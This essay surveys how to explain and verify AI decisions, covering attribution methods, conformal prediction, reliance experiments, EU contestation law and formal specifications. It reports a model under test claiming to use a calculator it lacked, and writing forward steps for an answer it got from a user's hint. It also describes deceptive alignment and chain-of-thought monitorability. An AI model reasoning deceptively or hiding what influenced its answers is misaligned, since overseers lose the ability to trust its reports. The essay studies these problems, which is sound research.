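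The hospital's records might not reveal overtreatment. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have done any harm, the patient recovers and the case looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would expose the error. Similarly, the lender finds out whether Ruth repays her loan but never whether Omar would have repaid his. In both settings, the decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome that would have shown it to be wrong, so errors of this kind are never recorded.

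An explanation that mentioned the postcode could help here if the reader knew the factory had closed. But one explained decision would be enough to prompt an investigation, and a hospital that had listed the algorithm's main inputs at the start could have marked the postcode for review. Véliz and colleagues also question the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, while developers keep changing algorithms, and many algorithms change as they take in new data.

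The oracle's past record may also fail to reveal rare errors. Suppose it always answers one type of question incorrectly, and that type comes up once in a hundred million questions. Its ten million past questions would have only about a 10% chance of including one. An explanation might expose the error when such a question arises, but somebody would have to read the explanations for all the other answers too. A careful reader who wrongly rejects one good explanation in a thousand would discard about 10,000 correct answers for every ten million checked. Losing those answers could be acceptable if a single wrong answer might launch a missile, but not if it might recommend a bad film.

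*The Secrets of Machine Learning (2019)*, a guide for data analysts, argues that high-stakes decisions require interpretable models because even one false alarm or missed case could be too many. But interpretable models also make errors, as do judges and doctors. High stakes justify extra checks, though whether an explanation is the best check depends on how many errors it catches.

The hardest case for a reliabilist is a system that behaves differently when it is under test. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training and testing but pursues other aims later. Such a model could have a perfect record until it stopped cooperating. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would pass them without sharing its developers' aims. Inspecting its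 internal workings might help, but an ordinary explanation of one answer probably wouldn't, since each answer it gave before it stopped cooperating could rest on good reasons.

### A confidence statement for each case

A system could state how sure it is of each decision without giving reasons. This would tell people less than an explanation but more than an average error rate, because they would know which decisions to check. A network's own probabilities are a poor measure of confidence unless someone has checked them against outcomes. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a statement with a mathematical guarantee.

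Suppose a version of the lender's network gives each applicant a probability of repaying. The lender takes 99 past loans that were not used in training and gives each a misfit score, equal to 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome. If the network gave a borrower a 0.8 probability of repaying and the borrower repaid, the loan's misfit score is 0.2. The 90th smallest of the 99 scores is 0.7.

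For each new applicant, the lender now lists every outcome with a misfit of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3. For someone with a 0.85 chance of repaying, the list contains only "repays". For someone with a 0.6 chance, it contains both "repays" and "defaults", so the lender has a person review the case.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99 borrowers, the new misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, and whenever it does, the list includes the true outcome. With n past loans and a permitted error rate of α, the lender uses the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

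P(the list includes the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument does not depend on any facts about the network, so the guarantee holds even for a very inaccurate one, which would produce many lists containing both outcomes.

The 90% is an average over applicants and over the possible choices of the 99 past loans, so it does not guarantee that Omar's list has a 90% chance of being right. If one applicant in 50 is a seasonal worker, the lists could be wrong for every seasonal worker and right for about 92% of everyone else, and the overall figure would still be 90%. Lists with a single outcome may also be right less often than 90% of the time. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants get lists with both outcomes, which cannot be wrong. If 10 of the 100 lists are wrong, all 10 must be among the 60 with a single outcome, so one in six of those is wrong.

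Guaranteeing 90% coverage for each individual input would be better, but the statistician Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do this without further assumptions. For example, an applicant's exact income and debt may not appear in the past loans. Those loans would look the same whether people with exactly those figures always repay or always default. To guarantee 90% coverage for the applicant in either case, a method would have to put each outcome on the list at least 90% of the time, whatever the network predicted, which would make the list useless.

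The lender can get a guarantee for seasonal workers as a group by calibrating on past loans to seasonal workers alone. It needs at least nine such loans before a 90% threshold exists, and somebody has to think of the group beforehand. To guarantee more than this, the lender must make assumptions, for instance that applicants with similar figures behave similarly. It also has to assume that the past loans represent the new applicants, which is doubtful when those loans include only applicants it approved.

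Conformal prediction undermines the assumption that only an explanation can distinguish one decision from another. When it lists both possible outcomes for an applicant, it marks that particular prediction as uncertain without giving reasons. But its guarantee holds only on average across applicants, so the objection that average reliability doesn't justify trust in an individual decision still applies, though less strongly.

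### Whether explanations improve people's reliance

The argument so far depends on the assumption that people use explanations well. Véliz and colleagues wonder whether transparency would protect doctors against automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a decision aid is. Patients benefit from a diagnosis only through what doctors do with it, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors used wisely could produce better results than a more accurate one that they misused.

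A useful explanation would lead people to follow advice more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Recent experiments show little sign of this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making (2026)*, participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation added. Their confidence rose, but the explanations brought no matching gain in accuracy. The researchers had told participants that the system was right about 76% of the time, so they could have expected to do far better by copying every answer, but neither this information nor the explanations led them to use the system fully.

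*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations (2026)* compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by explanations, some written to be extremely persuasive. People relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, especially when they saw only the prediction. Explanations increased reliance, but much of the increase came on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy barely changed. The breakdown into right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it would take a repeat to confirm that these explanations made people worse at spotting errors.

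The most favourable result comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)*, which measured how often people followed good advice and overrode bad advice. Explanations in ordinary language raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points when the advice combined all the evidence into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it kept the different types of evidence separate. But there was no detectable difference in how explanations affected people's likelihood of following right and wrong advice, and the researchers warn against concluding that people had learned to distinguish the two. The rate can rise just because people follow advice more often, as long as most of the advice is right.

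In the wolves and huskies experiment, explanations helped people discover that a whole classifier was bad, and the flaw was obvious once they saw it. In the newer experiments, by contrast, people had to decide case by case whether to accept advice from a system that was often right. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review, reports similarly mixed results among clinicians, whose trust may rise, fall or stay the same depending on how they see and interpret an explanation.

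These results are evidence against the claim that giving people an explanation is enough to make their trust well founded. They don't prove that accurate explanations of single decisions would be useless, because at least two of the three experiments used explanations in prose, which can sound convincing whether or not they match what the system computed.

### The right to contest a decision

People also want explanations so that they can contest a decision, which is a different purpose from predicting whether it is correct. Suppose a clerk typed Omar's debt as $60,000 when it was really $30,000. His income is the same as Ruth's, so with the right figure he would have had her score and received the loan. The network worked correctly on the number it received. Omar can point out the mistake if the lender tells him that it refused him because his debt exceeds his income, but not if it tells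 him only that the network is right 99.97% of the time.

Typing errors are common in long forms, and Rudin notes that they sometimes decide the outcome of bail hearings that use COMPAS. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of containing an error, about 73% of completed forms contain at least one. She also points out that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. A defendant who knew it could ask the judge to consider the crime separately.

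A decision can also be open to challenge when all the facts are right. Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor may be justified in believing an algorithm's result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Out of caution, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction alone is not enough to determine which doctor is right. Véliz and colleagues add that when an algorithm recommends a treatment directly, the recommendation may contain a judgement about, for example, how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. Patients cannot object to that judgement unless they can find out what it was.

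Someone can therefore have every reason to expect a decision to be correct and still owe the affected person an explanation. That person also needs a different explanation from the one an engineer might want. Omar needs to know which facts the lender used, how they counted against him and what would have changed the result, not the activations of neurons A and B.

European law takes roughly this approach. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not use it to understand or challenge the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh the company's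 interests against the person's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, gives a related right to people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Neither rule requires an account of every calculation. But the court's words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, so a company that uses a neural network has to find out which facts determined the outcome.

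## What explains a single decision

An explanation of a decision gives the reason a network turned a particular input into a particular output. It is faithful if it matches what the network computed, and plausible if it sounds convincing. If the lender told Omar that it refused him because he had recently changed jobs, he might believe it, since lenders often consider job changes. But the network takes in only income and debt, so the explanation would be false. A list of the network's activations would be faithful, but Omar would learn almost nothing from it.

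Two faithful explanations of the same decision can also differ, because people use "why" to ask different questions. Suppose a house has one smoke detector upstairs and one downstairs, and the fire alarm sounds if either detects smoke. Call the upstairs reading x₁ and the downstairs reading x₂, with 1 for smoke and 0 for no smoke. The alarm then computes x₁ OR x₂. If there is smoke on both floors, the input is (1, 1) and the alarm sounds.

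| Question | Type of explanation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much did each reading contribute? | Shapley values | One half each |
| Which readings guarantee the alarm, whatever the other one is? | Sufficient reason | Either reading alone |
| What would have to change to silence the alarm? | Counterfactual | Both readings |

Each answer is correct, but confusing them would lead to mistakes. Someone who learned that the upstairs smoke was given half the credit might open the upstairs windows and expect this to affect the alarm, but it would keep sounding until both floors were clear. Someone who knew only the counterfactual might think that the alarm sounds only when there is smoke on both floors, and worry that one broken detector would have kept it silent.

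Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to check, because anyone with access to the network can run it on the changed input. With the lender's original nine parameters, Omar would have received the loan if his debt had been below $42,500 instead of $60,000, or if his income had been above $54,000 instead of $40,000. Both statements are true, and the lender has to choose which to give him. A sufficient reason is harder to establish in a large network, because it requires a proof that covers every possible value of the remaining inputs.

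### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* popularized them for explaining networks, treating the inputs as the team and the output as the winnings. The method adds the inputs one at a time, credits each with the change in the output when it is added, and averages that credit over every possible order. Whether the upstairs or downstairs reading is added first, it raises the alarm's output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of one half.

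The general formula for the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S are added before i, and the second is the change in output when i is added to them. Two such sets leave out the upstairs reading. The empty set contributes ½ × (1 − 0) and the set containing the downstairs reading contributes ½ × (1 − 1), for a total of ½.

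The calculation depends on what it means for an input to be absent, since the alarm needs two readings to produce an output. Setting an absent reading to 0 gives each reading a share of ½. It is also common to average over the values the absent reading might have taken. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the alarm's average output with both readings absent is ¾, because three of the four possible inputs set it off. The first reading to be added then raises the output by only ¼, and each reading's share drops to ⅛. Both results are correct, but the first compares tonight with a house free of smoke and the second with an average night. A Shapley value therefore means little to someone who doesn't know which comparison was used.

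*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, draws on a proof that Shapley values are the only attributions of their kind with certain desirable properties. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) summarises three of them. The attributions must add up to the output they explain, a missing input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes the same amount or more. The proof shows how to divide the credit, but someone must first choose the comparison.

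Shapley values are also hard to compute. Thirty inputs can be present or absent in more than a billion combinations, and a photograph has far more than thirty pixels. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Lundberg and Lee's program, SHAP, therefore estimates them. To do so for any model, it assumes that the inputs vary independently and that the model is roughly linear. For the lender, the first assumption would mean considering combinations of income and debt that no real applicant has.

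### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is the program that Ribeiro and colleagues used to reveal the snow behind the wolves. It works on any classifier, because it only needs to run the classifier and record the output. For a photograph, it proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels. For a text, it would use the words.
2. It makes thousands of copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
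3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. It looks for a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few patches, that predicts the recorded probabilities as well as possible. The patches with the largest weights in this formula are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the formula g that makes

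Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )²

as small as possible, where f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z and π(z) is the copy's weight. A limit on the number of patches keeps the formula short enough to read. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

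The fire alarm has only four possible inputs, so LIME's answer can be worked out by hand. If all four count equally, the best formula is ¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂, and each reading's coefficient equals its Shapley value. But LIME is supposed to give more weight to inputs near the original. If the weight halves with each reading that changes from 1 to 0, the coefficients fall to ⅓. If each change instead cuts the weight to a tenth, they fall to 1/11. Someone has to choose what counts as "near", and here that choice changes the coefficients by more than a factor of five.

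None of these formulas is entirely faithful. With the halving weights, the formula predicts 1.11 for tonight's input, where the alarm gives 1, and 0.44 for a house without smoke, where the alarm gives 0. No weighted sum can match OR on all four inputs, because the effect of one reading depends on the other. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas can fail when a classifier is far from linear even close to the input, and that some behaviour can't be expressed in terms of patches. For example, a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, so no selection of patches explains it. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the user that figure with the explanation.

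LIME's explanation also varies from run to run, because it picks the altered copies of the input at random. Few people shown a highlighted photograph would guess that a second run might highlight something else. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this randomness and other sources of uncertainty in explanations.

### Maps that ignored the network

Other methods use the network's internal calculations to produce a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much it supposedly mattered. The simplest map shows the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. It can miss what matters. The fire alarm could run on a network with one neuron, which computes

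1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the neuron outputs 0 and a slight change to either reading has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero for both readings, which is correct for slight changes but a poor explanation of why the alarm is sounding. A method called integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, here (0, 0), to the actual input. The output rises over the first half of the path and is flat over the second, so each reading again gets one half.

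In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In another, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95% of those labels. The network could only have memorised them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. If a map describes what a network has learned, it should look very different after either change.

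Plain gradient maps passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed as the learned weights were randomized. It produces crisp pictures by discarding negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass. Maps from integrated gradients were harder to judge. The pattern of which pixels counted for and against the decision broke down almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, so someone checking by eye could have mistaken a map of a partly randomized network for a good explanation.

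Adebayo and colleagues explain the results by comparing the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in any picture without any training. Some saliency maps closely resembled its output. An outline of a bird seems like a good explanation for the label "bird" because people would point to the same pixels. These maps were therefore plausible for a reason unrelated to the network.

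According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. Later researchers have questioned whether the tests were fair to the rest. When a picture contains a single object, most of the relevant pixels belong to that object whatever the weights are, so two maps could look alike even if the method does depend on the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised test that combines several objects in one picture, and reports that guided backpropagation passes it. But passing is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because it shows only that the map depends on the network, and such a map can still be wrong about how the network works.

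### Why a correct attribution can mislead

A method can also satisfy every mathematical condition its designers set and still not help with a practical question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, every input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

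Suppose two lenders calculate scores from income alone. Both give 0 to an applicant with no income and 4 to an applicant with an income of 4. The first lender's score rises steadily with income, while the second's climbs to 5 at an income of 3 and then falls. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the second applicant's income to get an attribution of 4 from both lenders. But a small pay rise would raise this applicant's score with the first lender and lower it with the second. If a third lender's score climbed and then fell back to 0 at an income of 4, income would get an attribution of 0 even though the score changes with it.

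The theorem generalises this to any class of models rich enough to include such shapes, including ordinary ReLU networks. For these classes, no rule for reading these attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, or whether the input matters at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on clinical trials that made an inference the theorem rules out, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results.

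The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work well for the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated average performance over a family of simple polynomial models and ran tests on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and the methods sometimes failed there too. The theorem has exceptions, since most attribution methods are correct for linear models and the gradient is correct for very small changes.

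They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether a lower debt would help Omar, the lender can try every debt from $0 to $60,000 in steps of $1,000, which takes 61 runs, and compare the scores. This is less elegant than a single set of attributions but answers his question directly. A question about many inputs at once requires far more runs, since the number of combinations grows as it does for Shapley values.

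*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs instead. For the fire alarm, that could mean giving the pair of readings full credit for the alarm, without implying that either is half responsible.

### From inputs to internal steps

Shapley values, sufficient reasons and counterfactuals describe how the output depends on the inputs. They can't distinguish between networks that always give the same outputs but compute them differently. The alarm's network could instead have two neurons and compute

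ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

For readings of 0 and 1, this is also x₁ OR x₂. But the one-neuron network checks whether both floors are free of smoke and cancels the alarm if they are, whereas the two-neuron network passes on the upstairs reading and uses the downstairs one only if the upstairs one is 0. Tonight, the downstairs reading contributes nothing to the two-neuron network's output. Both networks give the same answers throughout the table, so someone who wants to know which computation took place has to look inside the network.

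The most developed way to explain a language model's output for a single input is the attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Both groups worked at Anthropic.

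A description in terms of neurons would be hard to read, because a typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a replacement network. It keeps the model's attention modules but replaces the neurons in the other blocks with a much larger number of features, each meant to respond to one recognisable thing. Training rewards the features for reproducing the output of the original blocks and penalises them for being active, so that only a few respond to each token. The replacement for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading the text that activates it, such as passages about Texas.

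The replacement only roughly reproduces the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for an 18-layer model on varied prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. Small errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

To explain a single prompt, researchers correct the feature-based copy of the model for that prompt. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original model's activations, an error term supplies the difference. The researchers also take the attention weights from the original and hold them fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms would guarantee it even if the features were nonsense. Nobody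 can interpret the error terms, so when they are large, much of the computation remains unexplained.

With these corrections, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by a connection strength that is fixed for the prompt. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. The attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow.

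Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the parts that most influence the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then group nodes with related meanings by hand and draw a simplified diagram, so the final explanation involves a good deal of human judgement.

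Finally, they test the diagram on the original model. They suppress a group of features, or push its activations below zero, and see whether other features and the output change as the arrows predict. This is the step that could show that the explanation is wrong, because the original model might work differently from its replacement.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have reached the same output in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or by recalling a link between Dallas and Austin that it had memorised from similar sentences in its training text.

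The graph contained both a path from Dallas to Austin through Texas and direct arrows that bypassed Texas. On the first path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together promoted "Austin".

The researchers then intervened on the original model:

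| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | Features for naming a capital weaken, and Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

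The last result is the most persuasive. The researchers took the California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the Dallas prompt doesn't mention California. If the model had only looked up a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, inserting those features should not have made it answer with California's capital. The experiment shows that the model can use a step about the state, and that this step affects its answer here.

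It doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes to the answer. When a network has parallel routes to one answer, blocking one may change nothing while the other is open, which is the same problem as with two floors full of smoke. Ameisen and colleagues defend their method by arguing that a mechanism can matter even if removing it would leave the output unchanged. They often find several mechanisms working at once, so "the reason" for an answer may be a misleading phrase for language models too.

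The same method can expose steps that aren't visible in the output. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When researchers inserted features for a different final word in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan ahead in the other poems or the replacement network lacked the right features.

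### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose their published examples because the method had worked on them, so the examples show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

The biggest omission is attention. Because the method copies the attention weights, it can show what information moved from one token to another but not why. In one example, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph showed little more than that Haiku answered "B" because it had marked option B as correct. The interesting part, how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year, was missing because it happened in the attention modules. Ameisen and colleagues call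 the graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

Error terms in the graphs can hide part of what led to a decision. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a malicious program, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a decision sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. For example, Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and it answers a question about a famous person partly because other features switch these off.

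Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the corrected replacement predicts the original model's response to an intervention. The predicted and actual responses were reasonably similar one layer after the intervention, but the discrepancies grew with each later layer, and the predicted size of an effect could become badly wrong. The interventions in the published examples are a less demanding test, because researchers usually changed whole groups of features, looked only at the direction of the effects and picked the layer that produced the largest effect. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also change the features that a replacement network uses.

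Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since reproduced and extended the method, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe on the website Neuronpedia. This wider use makes it less likely that the original results were peculiar to one company's models or code. However, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person still needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and more time for the tests. A bank making thousands of decisions a day could not explain each one this way. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that failing to find a problem with this method would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

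### A model's own account

Asking the model to explain its answer would take much less work. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

The attribution graph instead showed two routes to the answer. One set of features estimated its size, at around 92. Another set worked out the last digit from a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these pointed to 95, with no sign of a carried 1. Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, which was still about the right size but had the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

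Haiku's arithmetic was correct and its account was plausible, but the account was not faithful to how the model computed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but learned to add from updates that rewarded right answers, so nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method.

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers might be more trustworthy than an explanation it gives afterwards. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps can affect the answer. Developers train many recent models to write long passages of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, for this purpose. But the steps may not include everything that affected the answer.

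Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, which matched its written steps. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In the third example, the user asked it to multiply that cosine by 5 and mentioned having worked out an answer of 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it got this figure by dividing the user's answer by 5, though its written steps started with 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4.

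Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models leave an influence of this kind out of their reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint switched a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

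Models can often answer multiple-choice questions without writing out any steps, so these figures may not apply to tasks that require written steps. When an answer requires a long calculation, more of that calculation has to appear in the text. Even so, a hint that the model doesn't mention may still have affected its answer. Omissions like these lower a model's monitorability, which is how well people or programs can detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning.

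One can test a written explanation without examining the model's internals by changing whatever may have influenced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did this by varying the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning reached whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square root problem, Haiku expressed some second thoughts in its reasoning when the suggestion was wrong, but it got the right answer every time.

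## What it means for a network to be correct

A faithful explanation shows how a network reached its output, but someone still has to judge whether the output was right. To prove a network correct, someone has to make that judgement in advance by writing a specification, a precise statement of what the network must do over a defined set of inputs. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025), describe a specification as a set of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. In the earlier proof about the lender's network, the precondition was that two applicants have the same income and one has more debt, and the postcondition was that the one with more debt scores no higher.

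The value of a proof that a network meets its specification depends on how well the specification captures what people want. For some tasks it captures everything they want, and for others very little.

### Finding the largest number

Suppose a network receives K whole numbers between 0 and 99 and has to output the largest. The specification is

f(x₁, …, x_K) = max(x₁, …, x_K) for every such list of numbers.

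This specification covers the whole task, so a network proven to meet it never gives a wrong answer. Researchers have used the task to look for proofs short enough for a person to follow.

Even for a task as simple as finding the largest input, a careless specification can accept an incorrect network. If the specification requires only that the output be at least as large as every input, and no input exceeds 99, a network that always outputs 99 would meet it. The specification also has to require that the output is one of the inputs.

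An ordinary program of a few lines can find the largest number, so nobody needs a network for it. People usually train networks for tasks they can't specify completely.

### A rule for avoiding collisions

Engineers often know what a machine must never do, even when they can't say what it should do in every situation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks take in another aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with both aircraft's speeds. They score five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

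*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a program for proving properties of ReLU networks, used this prototype as its main test. One of the rules has four preconditions:

- The other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.
- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from this aircraft's heading by at least 3.10 radians (about 178°), so the two are flying almost directly towards each other.
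- This aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more.

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Few people would object to this rule, but it requires very little. At those speeds, the aircraft would close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. A network could satisfy the rule and still give its warning too late, or miss an aircraft approaching from the side. Engineers therefore write several such rules, but a network proven to satisfy them all could still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers.

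### Robust and wrong

Nobody can write a similar rule for recognising a husky, because nobody knows how to describe a husky in terms of pixel values. Researchers often prove local robustness instead, which means that no small change to a given input changes the network's decision. For an input x₀ and a distance ε, the specification is

decision(x) = decision(x₀) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

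For a photograph, this means that changing every pixel's brightness by up to ε leaves the label the same.

Omar's refusal is simple enough to check by hand, using the lender's original nine parameters. If ε is 0.5, which is $5,000, the most favourable case is an income of 4.5 and a debt of 5.5, because in this network extra income never lowers a score and extra debt never raises it. The score would be −2.5 and the lender would still refuse the loan, so the refusal is robust at this distance. The same calculation shows that it remains robust until ε reaches about 0.78.

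This proof does not depend on whether Omar would have repaid. If he would have, the refusal was a mistake, and the proof guarantees that the network would still refuse him if his figures were slightly different. The definition of robustness compares each nearby decision with the network's own decision at x₀, so a wrong decision can satisfy it as well as a right one, and a network that refused everyone would satisfy it for every applicant.

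Researchers can avoid this by requiring the nearby decisions to match the correct label instead of the network's own answer. This limits the method to examples that people have already labelled. They also have to assume that no change smaller than ε would alter the right answer.

The lender also shouldn't want every decision to be robust. Suppose a line of applicants runs from Omar to Ruth, each differing from the next by less than ε. If every decision were robust at that distance, they would all get the same decision, and the lender would have to refuse Ruth because it refused Omar. Any network that approves some applicants and refuses others must therefore fail the test near the dividing line.

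Dolcetti and colleagues cite a finding that training networks to be provably robust can drastically reduce their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Norms with no agreed formal statement

Some norms have several formal versions, and these can conflict. Dolcetti and colleagues distinguish group fairness, which requires the same pattern of decisions for protected groups as for the whole population, from individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people. If one group has more debt on average, the lender's network could make the same decision for all applicants with the same figures and still approve that group's applicants less often. Proving that a network has one of these properties would not show which one the lender should want.

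The norm "do not help with serious harm" has no agreed formal version. A ban on certain words would block a doctor asking about overdoses and miss a poisoner who phrased the question differently. The same list of dangerous drug combinations could save one reader's life and help another kill someone. Whether an answer helps with harm depends on what the reader does with it, which is not part of the network's input.

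*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that a formal rule against harming people would need definitions of both harm and causation. It cites theoretical proposals for each but concedes that neither is easy to formalise in general. It suggests using several specifications at once, or weighting a range of them by plausibility. This would make a mistake in any one less damaging, though all of them could still omit the same harm.

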